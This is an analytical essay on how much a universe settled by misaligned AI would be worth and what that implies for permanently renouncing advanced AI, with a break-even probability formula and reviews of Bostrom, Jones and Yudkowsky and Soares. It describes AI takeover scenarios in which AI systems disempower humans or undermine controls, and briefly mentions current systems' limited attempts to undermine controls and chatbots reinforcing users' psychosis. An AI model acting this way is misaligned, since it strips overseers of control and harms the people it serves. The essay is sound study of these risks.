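# The value of a cosmos settled by misaligned AI, and what it implies for giving up advanced AI forever

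## The futures being compared

The people who build advanced artificial intelligence could lose control of it. Most writing on that danger is about how likely it is and how engineers or governments might prevent it. If it happened, AI systems with their own goals might spread from Earth to other stars and use them for billions of years. Writers disagree about whether such a universe would be worthless, valuable in its own way, or worse than no civilisation at all. The case for never building advanced AI depends partly on how bad that outcome would be.

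*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human capability. "Advanced AI" means systems of that kind or stronger. A system that is very capable in one narrow field, or general but in need of constant human oversight, has only part of the combination.

### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

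*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes several ways in which researchers use the word "misaligned". Some mean that a system does its job badly, as when a language model makes up a fact. Others mean that it has bad social effects, as when a recommender system maximises clicks, exactly as its owners want, but polarises the people who use it. Researchers who worry about takeover call a system misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, so for them the target of the optimisation is what needs aligning.

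The takeover sense is the one that matters for the long-run future. Misaligned AI here means AI that acts on goals that differ from what its builders, on reflection, wanted. The words "on reflection" extend the definition to an AI that faithfully carries out a foolish instruction. The difference in goals could be slight or enormous, and the AI need not bear anyone ill will, so calling an AI misaligned does not settle how good or bad a universe under its control would be.

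An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control of the future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) summarizes the usual reasoning. If AI progress accelerates sharply, AI systems will be able to outsmart humans, and their combined cognitive capability will far exceed humanity's. Many will probably pursue goals. Where those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer to have full control and may disempower the humans trying to control them.

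According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose effective influence over how AI runs things and never again have a realistic means of recovering it. Heavy dependence on machines is not enough, nor is a loss of control that ends after some years.

A takeover can also happen without a fight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" to cover both AI systems undermining human controls in pursuit of their own goals and people passively ceding control, perhaps by letting AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It describes evidence of component capabilities, such as limited attempts by today's systems to undermine controls in some scenarios, but does not claim that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The gradual route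 creates a borderline case. If people deliberately chose AI successors and would still endorse the choice after thinking it through, the result belongs with the human-settled future described below. If they drifted into the same arrangement against their wishes and could not get out, it is a takeover.

### Why a takeover differs from an asteroid strike

If an asteroid killed every human, other animals might survive, and one of their lineages might evolve into a species capable of engineering after some hundreds of millions of years. Until then, nothing from Earth would try to settle the rest of the universe.

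After an AI takeover, the AI would still have goals, and its technology would be at least as good as that of the civilisation it displaced. Matter and energy help with almost any large goal, and space contains far more of both than Earth does, so the AI would have a reason to go and collect them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think it likely that misaligned AI would colonise space. They add that it might create many digital minds as tools, and that an AI with values unrelated to ours would probably not care how those minds fared.

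"Human extinction" can therefore mean two different futures, one in which the stars go unused and another in which machines use them all. People who think AI successors count as much as human ones also start from this contrast. But an AI with modest or short-lived goals could take over Earth and stay there, or seize control and then break down. Either outcome would be more like the aftermath of the asteroid than like a settled galaxy.

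### Four futures

The reachable universe is the part of space that travellers from Earth could in principle get to. Its fate differs greatly between the futures being compared, and it helps to follow a single star in another galaxy through each of them. The details are illustrations, not forecasts.

In the human-settled cosmos, humans or successors they chose have spread through the reachable universe with the help of aligned AI. Ten billion people live in habitats around our star. Some have bodies much like ours; others run as software on computers powered by the star. They raise children and argue about how to govern the habitats, which AI systems maintain in ways the inhabitants would endorse.

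In the AI-settled cosmos, misaligned AI has taken control and spread instead. Machinery surrounds the same star and captures the same light, but it serves an aim that no human wanted. It might be calculating ever more digits of some number, or making copies of an object that happened to score well during the AI's training. Perhaps millions of subordinate digital minds keep the machinery running. A distant astronomer might be unable to tell this star from the human-settled one. Humans may survive on Earth, protected but with no say in any of this, or there may be none left.

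In the restrained future, humanity never builds advanced AI. By the year 3000, there might be ten billion people on Earth and a town on Mars. They might have excellent medicine, much of it designed with narrow software, and inspectors who visit chip factories to make sure that no one is building anything more general. Depending on what people can do without advanced AI, they may never leave the solar system, or they may send out slow ships that take many thousands of years to reach another star.

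In the empty cosmos the star shines for billions of years and goes out, and no one ever uses its light.

### The empty cosmos as zero

Whether an AI-settled cosmos would be good or bad depends on what it is compared with. The natural baseline, with a value of zero, is an empty cosmos, meaning a reachable universe whose resources no one ever uses. A future with positive value is better than this baseline, and one with negative value is worse. Lives already lived are the same in every case, so they don't affect the comparison.

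A is the value of the human-settled cosmos, M is the value of the AI-settled cosmos, and R is the value of the restrained future. For most purposes only the ratios between these values matter. Dividing by A gives the human-settled cosmos a value of 1, the AI-settled cosmos a value of m = M/A, and the restrained future a value of r = R/A. If m is 0.3, an AI-settled cosmos is worth three tenths as much as a human-settled one. If m is −2, it is twice as bad as the human-settled one is good. This assumes that A is positive.

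Each letter stands for an average over the many ways that future might go, weighted by how likely each is. This matters most for M, where a small chance of a very bad outcome can determine the sign of the average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten AI-settled universes would be worth nothing and the tenth would be worth −0.5, on the scale where a human-settled universe is worth 1. Then m is −0.05, although the typical AI-settled universe is neutral.

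The restrained future has nonzero value because people live in it, most of them presumably glad to be alive, and there is some chance that they slowly expand into space. There is also some chance of disaster, since nuclear war and engineered pandemics can happen without advanced AI. R has to be averaged over all these possibilities.

Zero is a point on the scale, not a prediction of what would happen without humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if humans vanished, a later species from Earth or extraterrestrials might colonise the universe. They add that the universe may already contain things of moral importance that we have failed to notice. Either possibility would shift the real value of human absence away from zero, in a direction that is hard to know.

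### How many lives the reachable universe could hold

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the standard case that settled futures matter enormously. He observes that stars are burning now with nobody to benefit, and estimates how many people they could support. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and takes it to contain about ten trillion (10¹³) stars.

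His lower estimate assumes ordinary biological humans. If ten billion could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. His higher estimate allows for people simulated on computers. Drawing on earlier work, Bostrom assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or less. Multiplying the first figure by the number of stars and dividing by the second gives room for 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, then about 10³⁸ potential lives go unlived in each century that the supercluster stays unsettled, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. On the biological estimate, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

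These figures are rough orders of magnitude based on speculative engineering, and Bostrom says that their exact values matter less than their huge size. They cover only the supercluster, which holds a small part of the resources that a civilisation could colonise.

An Earth-bound humanity would be tiny by comparison. Ten billion people are one ten-trillionth of the 10²³ biological humans a settled supercluster could hold at a time, and Earth will become uninhabitable long before the last stars burn out. Even a one-in-a-million chance of settling the supercluster with biological humans gives an expected population of 10¹⁷ at a time, ten million times what Earth would hold. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude more generally that even if staying on Earth were the likeliest outcome, it would contain only a small fraction of the beings one should expect to exist, and so only a small fraction of the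 expected value or disvalue.

Whether to accept that conclusion depends on how one values lives. It follows most directly from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it. Bostrom argues that it also follows from views that value relationships, character or beauty as well as happiness, provided that some significant part of what is good adds up across people and does not shrink too fast with distance in time. He also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think it true of lives today, and because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely arrange at least minimally good conditions. That reasoning concerns a civilisation that cares about its inhabitants. If the same stars went to machines with other aims, Bostrom's calculations would by themselves show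 only that the amount at stake, good or bad, would be very large.

### Giving up AI forever and delaying it

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters far more than settling the cosmos quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people today could cause would last for years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which he defines as one that annihilates intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, would forfeit all the value that settlement could bring. By his reckoning, cutting the risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million.

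The argument's name now causes some confusion because Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delayed expansion, while later writers often use it for the much greater loss from expansion that fails or goes wrong (see the reference entry *astronomical waste*).

For someone who adds up welfare in this way, a pause in AI development loses almost nothing. Waiting a century gives up about one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by as little as a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Permanent renunciation, by contrast, gives up all chance of the human-settled cosmos that advanced AI might have made possible and leaves the restrained future instead, a loss equal to the whole gap between A and R. That gap may be nearly all of A if people without advanced AI never leave the solar system, or small if they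 settle the galaxies anyway, a few million years late, because renunciation would then amount to a delay. The size of the gap and the value of m determine the break-even probability, the chance of AI takeover at which building advanced AI and giving it up forever have equal expected value.

Whether a policy turns out to be a delay or a permanent renunciation depends on how long it lasts, not on what was intended. If a treaty bans advanced AI "forever" but lapses after three hundred years, it was a delay. A moratorium that every generation renews becomes a renunciation, even though no one ever voted for one.

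Delay looks much worse to someone who cares chiefly about people alive today, many of whom would die while waiting. Bostrom (2026) takes this perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that, for existing people, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But the paper is about when to build superintelligence, and Bostrom notes when introducing it that he has set aside the impersonal perspective, from which the fate of the wider universe would count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore does not estimate the value of an AI-settled cosmos.

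### Three answers

Three broad answers to that question have defenders.

- An AI-settled cosmos would be worth about zero, much the same as one in which the stars burn unused.
- It would have positive value, which might be a small fraction of the value of a human-settled cosmos or might equal or exceed it.
- It would be far worse than nothing, so that an empty universe would be much the better outcome.

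## How the answer sets the break-even probability

Two people can agree on how likely an AI takeover is and still disagree about whether to build advanced AI, because one thinks an AI-settled cosmos would be worthless and the other thinks it would be terrible. A short calculation shows how much their conclusions should differ. It assumes a single choice between building advanced AI now and giving it up forever, made by someone who wants to maximize expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

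### Deriving the formula

Let p be the probability that building advanced AI leads to a takeover and an AI-settled cosmos. Suppose for now that the only other result is the human-settled cosmos, which then has probability 1 − p. The expected value of building is

(1 − p)A + pM.

The value of renouncing is R. The two options are equally good when

(1 − p)A + pM = R.

The left side equals A − p(A − M). Rearranging gives p(A − M) = A − R, so the break-even probability is

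p* = (A − R)/(A − M).

Dividing top and bottom by A turns this into

p* = (1 − r)/(1 − m).

If A is greater than both R and M, renouncing is the better bet when p is above p*, and building is better when p is below it.

The three values can be placed on a line, with A at the top. The numerator is the distance from A down to R, and the denominator is the distance from A down to M. So p* is how far down the restrained future (R) lies, as a fraction of the distance from the human-settled cosmos (A) to the AI-settled one (M). If A is 100, R is 20 and M is −60, the distances are 80 and 160, and p* is one half. An even gamble between 100 and −60 is worth 20 on average, which equals R.

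The value of r is an input to the formula. Suppose that humanity gives up advanced AI and then either settles the universe about as well as it would have with AI's help, or stays at home, which is worth almost nothing by comparison. Then r is roughly humanity's chance of settling the universe, so r = 0.01 means a one per cent chance and r = 0.5 means even odds. Both values are illustrative, as are the values of m in the table.

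| m (value of an AI-settled cosmos) | p* if r = 0.01 | p* if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none: building is always better | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| −100 | about 0.01 | about 0.005 |

### What the numbers imply

If m is at least as large as r, no probability of takeover justifies renouncing, because even if takeover were certain, the future would be at least as good as the restrained one. Someone who accepts this would still want to prevent a takeover, since A is greater than M, but giving up AI forever would be the wrong way to do it. When r is 0.01, the case for renunciation fails if an AI-settled cosmos is worth at least a hundredth of a human-settled one.

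With r that small, it hardly matters for this decision whether an AI-settled cosmos is worth zero or slightly more. The break-even probability is already 0.99 at m = 0, and the probability of a takeover cannot exceed 1, so the dispute affects only people who are at least 99 per cent sure of a takeover. Negative values of m can change the break-even probability much more. It falls to 0.90 at m = −0.1 and to about one half at m = −1, where an AI-settled cosmos is as bad as a human-settled one is good.

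When r is large, positive values of m can also change the decision. Someone who thinks r is 0.5 and puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent should renounce if m is 0 or 0.1. If m is 0.3, the break-even probability is 0.71, and the same person should build.

Disagreement about r matters less to people who think a cosmos settled by misaligned AI would be terrible. The break-even probabilities in the two columns differ by 49 percentage points at m = 0 but by only half a point at m = −100. Someone who accepts m = −100 can favour renunciation at a takeover risk of 2 per cent without deciding whether humans could reach other stars on their own.

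As m falls without limit, p* goes to zero. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* presents similar reasoning, in which any probability of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain, at least when the loss is plausible enough to take seriously. On the scale used here, an empty cosmos is worth zero, so human extinction alone would not be an infinite loss. The outcome would have to be infinitely bad. Renunciation would also have to remove the danger completely. If a secret project might still build the AI, R would be infinitely negative too, and comparing expected values would no longer give an answer. The comparison would also fail if a human-settled cosmos were infinitely good.

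### Uncertainty about the value of an AI-settled cosmos

Few people can be sure what m is, but the formula uses only its average. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that m is −100 and that otherwise it is zero. The average is −1, so at r = 0.01 the break-even probability is 0.495, the same as if m were certain to be −1. Being 99 per cent confident that an AI-settled cosmos would be worth nothing therefore does not justify using 0.99, the break-even probability for m = 0.

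The values have to be averaged first, and p* worked out from that average. Working out p* for each possibility and averaging the results gives 0.98 in this example, which is badly wrong. A break-even probability can't fall below zero however awful the outcome is, so averaging break-even probabilities loses most of the information about how awful it is.

Good possibilities count towards the average in the same way. If the other 99 per cent of cases had m = 0.5 rather than zero, the average would be about −0.5 and p* would rise to 0.66.

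The break-even probability p* is very sensitive to the chance of the worst case, m = −100. If that chance is one in a thousand, and m is zero otherwise, p* is 0.90. If it is one in ten, p* is 0.09. Nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart, so any precise break-even figure that rests on a small chance of an enormous loss is unreliable. Setting the chance at zero would be just as precise and no better supported.

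When A is uncertain, m should be the average of M divided by the average of A, not the average of the ratios M/A. Averaging the ratios gives a case where little is at stake as much weight as an equally likely case where much is at stake. Suppose it is equally likely that A is 100 and M is 0, or that A is 1 and M is −1. The ratios are 0 and −1, which average −0.5. But the average of M is −0.5 and the average of A is 50.5, so the correct m is about −0.01. At r = 0.01, using the correct m raises p* from 0.66 to 0.98.

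Because A and M are averages, the formula does not require every future to be either wonderful or worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues against assuming such a division. It finds three possible grounds for the assumption inadequate: that surviving societies will converge on a near-best form, that value has an upper bound, and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than most others. If that is right, people may be able to change the quality of a future as well as the odds of getting it. For example, at r = 0.01, making takeovers less bad, so that the average m rose from −1 to −0.5, would raise p* from 0.495 to 0.66 even if takeovers remained just as likely.

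### Catastrophes that leave the cosmos empty

Building advanced AI could also end in disaster without anyone or anything settling the stars, for instance if people used AI to design a pandemic that left no survivors. Let e be the probability that building leads to an empty cosmos, and let p stand, as before, for the probability of an AI-settled one. The empty cosmos adds nothing to the expected value, so building is now worth (1 − p − e)A + pM, and the break-even probability becomes

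p* = (1 − r − e)/(1 − m).

At r = 0.01 and m = −1, a 10 per cent chance of an empty cosmos lowers p* from 0.495 to 0.445. If e is greater than 1 − r, renouncing is better even when there is no risk of an AI-settled cosmos.

Some people find it easier to start from the total probability of catastrophe. If a share s of catastrophes produces an AI-settled cosmos and the rest leave the cosmos empty, the average catastrophe is worth sm, and the break-even probability of a catastrophe of either kind is (1 − r)/(1 − sm). For example, if m = −10, r = 0.01 and one catastrophe in ten leads to settlement, the break-even probability is 0.495, compared with 0.09 if every catastrophe led to settlement.

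*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that "p(doom)" typically refers to the probability of human extinction within the twenty-first century. Extinction and an AI-settled cosmos can each happen without the other, so a public estimate of p(doom) cannot simply be used as p in the formula.

### When A is not the largest value

So far we have assumed that A is greater than both R and M. Someone might doubt this because, for example, they expect people with obedient AI to entrench a cruel regime across the galaxy. If A and M are both less than R, renouncing is better at every probability of takeover, because success and failure both lead to a worse future than renouncing does.

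If A is less than R but M is greater than R, the usual rule reverses, and building is worthwhile only if a takeover is likely enough, because only the takeover is worth more than R. With A = 1, R = 2 and M = 5, building is better when p is above one quarter. If M is greater than A and A is greater than R, building is better whatever p is.

Anyone using the formula should first check the order of A, R and M, because the same result can occur when the right choices are opposite. When A = 1, R = 2 and M = 0, the formula gives −1 and the right choice is to renounce. When A = 2, R = 1 and M = 3, it also gives −1, but the right choice is to build. If A is negative, the ratios r and m are also misleading, because dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the values. It is then safer to use A, R and M directly.

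### Published versions of the calculation

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains a simple model of the same form as this one. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. If x is the risk of disaster, building superintelligence raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below 97 per cent.

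In the notation used here, r is 40/1,400, or about 0.03, and m is 0. The value of r is small only because it compares a short lifespan with a much longer one, and other galaxies play no part in it. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence raises life expectancy only to 60 years. If the quality of life doesn't improve, r is two thirds and the break-even risk is one third. The value of m is 0 because Bostrom counts only existing people and leaves "digital minds with moral status" for other work.

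In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones reaches much more cautious figures in some cases. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. A planner acting for everyone decides how long to run it. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk multiplied by this value of life is no more than the growth rate.

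At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the AI should run for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which means that extra consumption loses value faster, the AI should run for only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is about 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the planner should not switch the AI on in any of these cases. Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up", so his results illustrate how the choice depends on the assumptions and do not estimate a safe level of risk.

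These totals are not break-even probabilities either, because Jones's planner stops when another year would do more harm than good, at a point where the whole gamble is still favourable. His figures can still go into the formula as a single gamble. With logarithmic utility, the 55-fold gain raises welfare from 6 units to 10, so r is 0.6 and p* is 0.4. With a coefficient of 2, welfare can never exceed 7 units however rich people become, so even infinite consumption would give an r of 6/7 and a p* of only 1/7.

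So Bostrom's 97 per cent and Jones's low percentages come from different values of r. In both models extinction is worth zero. Bostrom counts the gain in years of life, and in his simple model the thousandth year is as good as the tenth. Jones counts it mainly in goods and services, and people value additional goods and services less the more they already have. When he adds better medicine to his model, so that AI also reduces mortality, large risks of extinction can become acceptable there too.

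*Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, links these cutoffs to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter". It also includes the objection that the paper omits the true arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". Jones's model does include later generations, but their number is the same whether or not the planner uses AI, so it multiplies the gains and losses equally and cancels out. The model therefore leaves out any effect of the choice on how many people ever live. Including that effect could raise or lower the acceptable risk. If people could settle the universe only with AI, r would be far lower than in Jones's model and the acceptable risk far higher. If they would settle it anyway, the gain from faster growth would be small compared with everything that extinction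 would destroy, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

Growiec and Prettner extend this economic approach to several kinds of takeover, including some in which extinction comes only later. They find that a planner who cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero may prefer not to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. That result can reverse if utility has no upper limit, so that growth can make human lives better without bound. Their measure of welfare is explicitly human-centred, so it excludes anything that might be good or bad for the machines themselves after humans were gone.

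None of these calculations includes a separate value for an AI-settled cosmos, so their break-even figures belong in the table row where m is 0. A negative m would lower them. At Bostrom's r of about 0.03, changing m to −1 would lower his break-even probability from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent, but this would mean dropping his restriction to people alive today.

### Why a high break-even probability does not mean building now

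The formula compares building now with never building, and leaves out waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* includes it. The model assumes that humanity faces some risk of extinction every year without superintelligence, and that deploying superintelligence becomes less dangerous as safety research advances. If the yearly background risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, humanity will eventually die out unless it deploys the technology, so any chance of success is better than never trying. The model sets s-risks aside, so this is the case in which r and m are both zero and p* is 1.

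The best time to deploy comes only when another year of safety research would add less to the chance of success than that year's background risk would take away. If the danger of deployment falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, that point arrives when the danger is down to about 1 per cent. On this model, almost any gamble is better than permanent renunciation, but waiting until the gamble is fairly safe is better still. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, so it has reason to deploy sooner. A new safety technique could therefore increase the total danger if it persuades such a government to deploy while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

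Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to combine these two attitudes. According to Bostrom, they regard disaster as almost certain and propose a treaty with no end date, yet appear to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. The formula is consistent with that position. If r is 0.01, m is 0 and the chance of takeover today is 95 per cent, building now is worth 0.05, compared with 0.01 for renouncing AI forever. If a century of research could cut the risk to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth almost 0.5, about ten times as much as building now.

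## The argument that an AI-settled cosmos is worth about zero

People who work on the long-run future usually estimate that an AI-settled cosmos would be worth about zero. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes a prevailing approach that groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as "roughly zero-value" futures to avoid. Extinction would leave the galaxies idle and a takeover would fill them with machinery, but Yudkowsky and Soares have done much to explain why that machinery might be worth nothing. Their reasoning rests on four premises.

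1. An AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. What makes a future good has many parts, and losing just one of the critical ones would leave almost no value.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI all of those parts.
4. A powerful AI that puts every available resource towards its own goals leaves little room for goods it does not seek.

If all four hold, misaligned AI will probably fill the reachable universe with something that has almost no positive value. The total value would be about zero only if the AI did not also fill the universe with suffering, which could be a by-product of something it wants.

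### Why intelligence would not supply good goals

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal (something it wants for its own sake) is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It might surpass every human at physics, engineering and persuasion, and use that ability to turn planets into paperclips. The general idea is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*.

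In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without the payment.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the 2025 online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why such a mind might never come to see its goal as silly, using the example of an AI that wants tiny titanium cubes. Suppose someone urges this AI to rebuild itself as a mind that pursues happiness. It correctly foresees that its new self would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also foresees that the new self would use resources for happiness that could have gone into cubes, so it declines. People would similarly refuse a pill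 that made them obsessed with titanium cubes, even knowing that after swallowing it they would beg to keep the obsession.

The pill example shows why an AI with settled goals would keep them, but it applies less to an AI whose goals are still forming. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that programmers can't write a complex final goal into a machine in advance, so the machine has to learn it. They think learning what to aim at amounts to reasoning about what is worth aiming at. If so, greater intelligence might lead to better goals. But a system can also learn to aim at whatever its training rewards without considering whether that is worthwhile, so the critics' argument shows at most that good goals are one possible result.

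The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as ones that make paperclips. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly argues that advocates of AI safety treat the claim that unfriendly AI is possible as if it showed that unfriendly AI is likely. The thesis removes one reason for optimism, that a sufficiently clever machine would be bound to have good values, but any estimate of how likely bad values are has to come from facts about how people build AI.

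### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. These morals include "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals. He thinks a good future could still be full of beings who look nothing like us and pursue pleasures we can't imagine.

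Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. He also considers a mind that values the feelings people enjoy, but not the events those feelings are about. It might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that valued everything except experience might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, although he admits that he does not quite know whether this is possible.

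In these examples value behaves more like a product than a sum. If a good future had ten parts whose values added up, losing one would remove about a tenth of the total. If the values multiplied, losing any one part would reduce the total to zero. Yudkowsky doesn't go that far, since he accepts that some losses would still leave some value, but multiplication helps to explain why he worries about near misses. Suppose, for illustration, that training captures each of ten critical parts with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of capturing all ten is then about 35 per cent. If the probability for each part is 50 per cent, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

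However, independence is a strong assumption. If an AI acquires human concerns together, because they appear in the same stories and arguments, the chance that it has all of them could be close to the chance that it has any particular one.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* also sets a weaker requirement than detailed inheritance of human values. It puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of the most important human qualities, and suggests that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. It adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these few qualities. Those aliens would have inherited nothing from human morals, yet they would presumably build something worth having. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest wording of *Value is Fragile*.

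### Whether boredom matters so much

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a capable mind does not need something like boredom to keep it from getting stuck in a rut and missing better options. It can instead calculate how long to keep trying new things before settling on the best found so far, a problem known as the exploration-exploitation tradeoff. Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy to test every plausible recipe, without trying the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the winning cheesecake and eat that forever, which would not be a mistake by its own standards.

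An objector in the LessWrong discussion *Complex value systems are required to realize* calls it baseless to suppose that minds with purely instrumental boredom would create a worthless future. Expanding through the galaxy is useful for almost any goal, and the objector thinks this fits badly with the picture of a mind that explores first and then settles into tedious repetition. The objection may be right about the early period. But if the reachable universe is finite and the AI has a stable goal, new discoveries should eventually stop being worth the resources they take, and most of the resources might still be unused by then.

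The verdict on the repeated experience is in some respects more doubtful than the prediction. Some readers of Yudkowsky thought that an endlessly replayed peak experience sounded like a good outcome. Anyone who adds up welfare has reason to agree, because the billionth replay feels as good as the first to whoever has it. *Losing the Future*, also in the book's supplement, says that galaxies tiled with the smallest brains that can feel maximum pleasure would likely be an "incomprehensible tragedy", but only relative to the richer future that could have been. Such a future could still be far better than an empty one. Losing the dislike of repetition therefore reduces a future's value to zero only on views in which repetition itself destroys most of the value.

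The case for zero is much stronger if the cosmos contains no conscious beings, because on most theories of welfare it would then contain no welfare. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether AI would be conscious, which is a separate dispute.

### What training would instil

Yudkowsky and Soares regard human kindness as an accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess at how it arose. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each had a brain much like everyone else's, so they evolved the ability to use their own brains to imitate other people's thoughts. The imitation also affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love then blurred together into a more general goodwill.

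Gradient descent, which trains most modern AI by adjusting a model's internal numbers little by little to improve its score, can't take the same shortcut. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain that it can reuse to model humans, so it has to learn about them from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even humans came to care about outsiders partly because of culture. They think that Christian universalism played a real part in ending most slavery, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same history. They would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think that an AI is much less likely to care than an alien society.

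This evolutionary story is speculative, and it shows only that AI can't become kind in that particular way. Today's AI might instead become kind by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that most thinking about AI risk from before about 2022 relied on the premise that no one could convey human values to a computer, and that language models have shown this premise to be false. It also warns against confusing a tractable problem with a solved one.

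Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that training on human data makes an AI likelier to care about what humans care about, but not by enough to help much. They compare it to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is astronomically more likely but still hopeless. An AI may learn what "kindness" means without steering towards kindness as people mean it, and they cite chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* adds that predicting many different people takes different machinery from being one of them. Developers also now train models on other things, such as solving mathematical problems and giving answers that another AI rates highly.

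The distinction between understanding a value and acting on it is sound, but the monkeys are a poor comparison. They type at random, whereas an AI trained on human text starts with human concepts, and people then reward it for using those concepts in ways they like. Its goals will not be a random draw from all possible goals. If they are wrong, they may well resemble something human without quite matching it, like a drive to produce conversations that a rater would have approved of.

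The closer an AI's goals are to human ones, the more the estimate of zero depends on value being extremely fragile. Human-like goals could also make the future worse than zero, because an AI whose goals involve something resembling people might create beings who can suffer.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain than their comparison with monkeys suggests. If forced to give a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 per cent, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still. They say neither would shock them, because pleasure and consciousness are plausible, if oversimplified, solutions to problems that many minds face. A sense of humour is much stranger for an AI to develop.

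### Goods that no one seeks

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a misaligned AI would produce valuable things by accident. They think the main reason to expect any particular feature of minds in the distant future is that something wants it there. Joy takes matter and energy, which an AI that values only titanium cubes would rather use to make cubes, and it would have billions of years to find and remove the waste.

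Complicated goals would not necessarily make an AI-settled cosmos more valuable. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, again from the supplement, includes a parable that Soares first wrote in 2023. An engineer takes comfort in the thought that AI will not have simple values. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. Vaguely human-shaped figures act out strange dances that satisfy drives left over from the AI's training. The result is complex, since no two shows are alike, but nobody is watching and the AI has no feelings about any of it.

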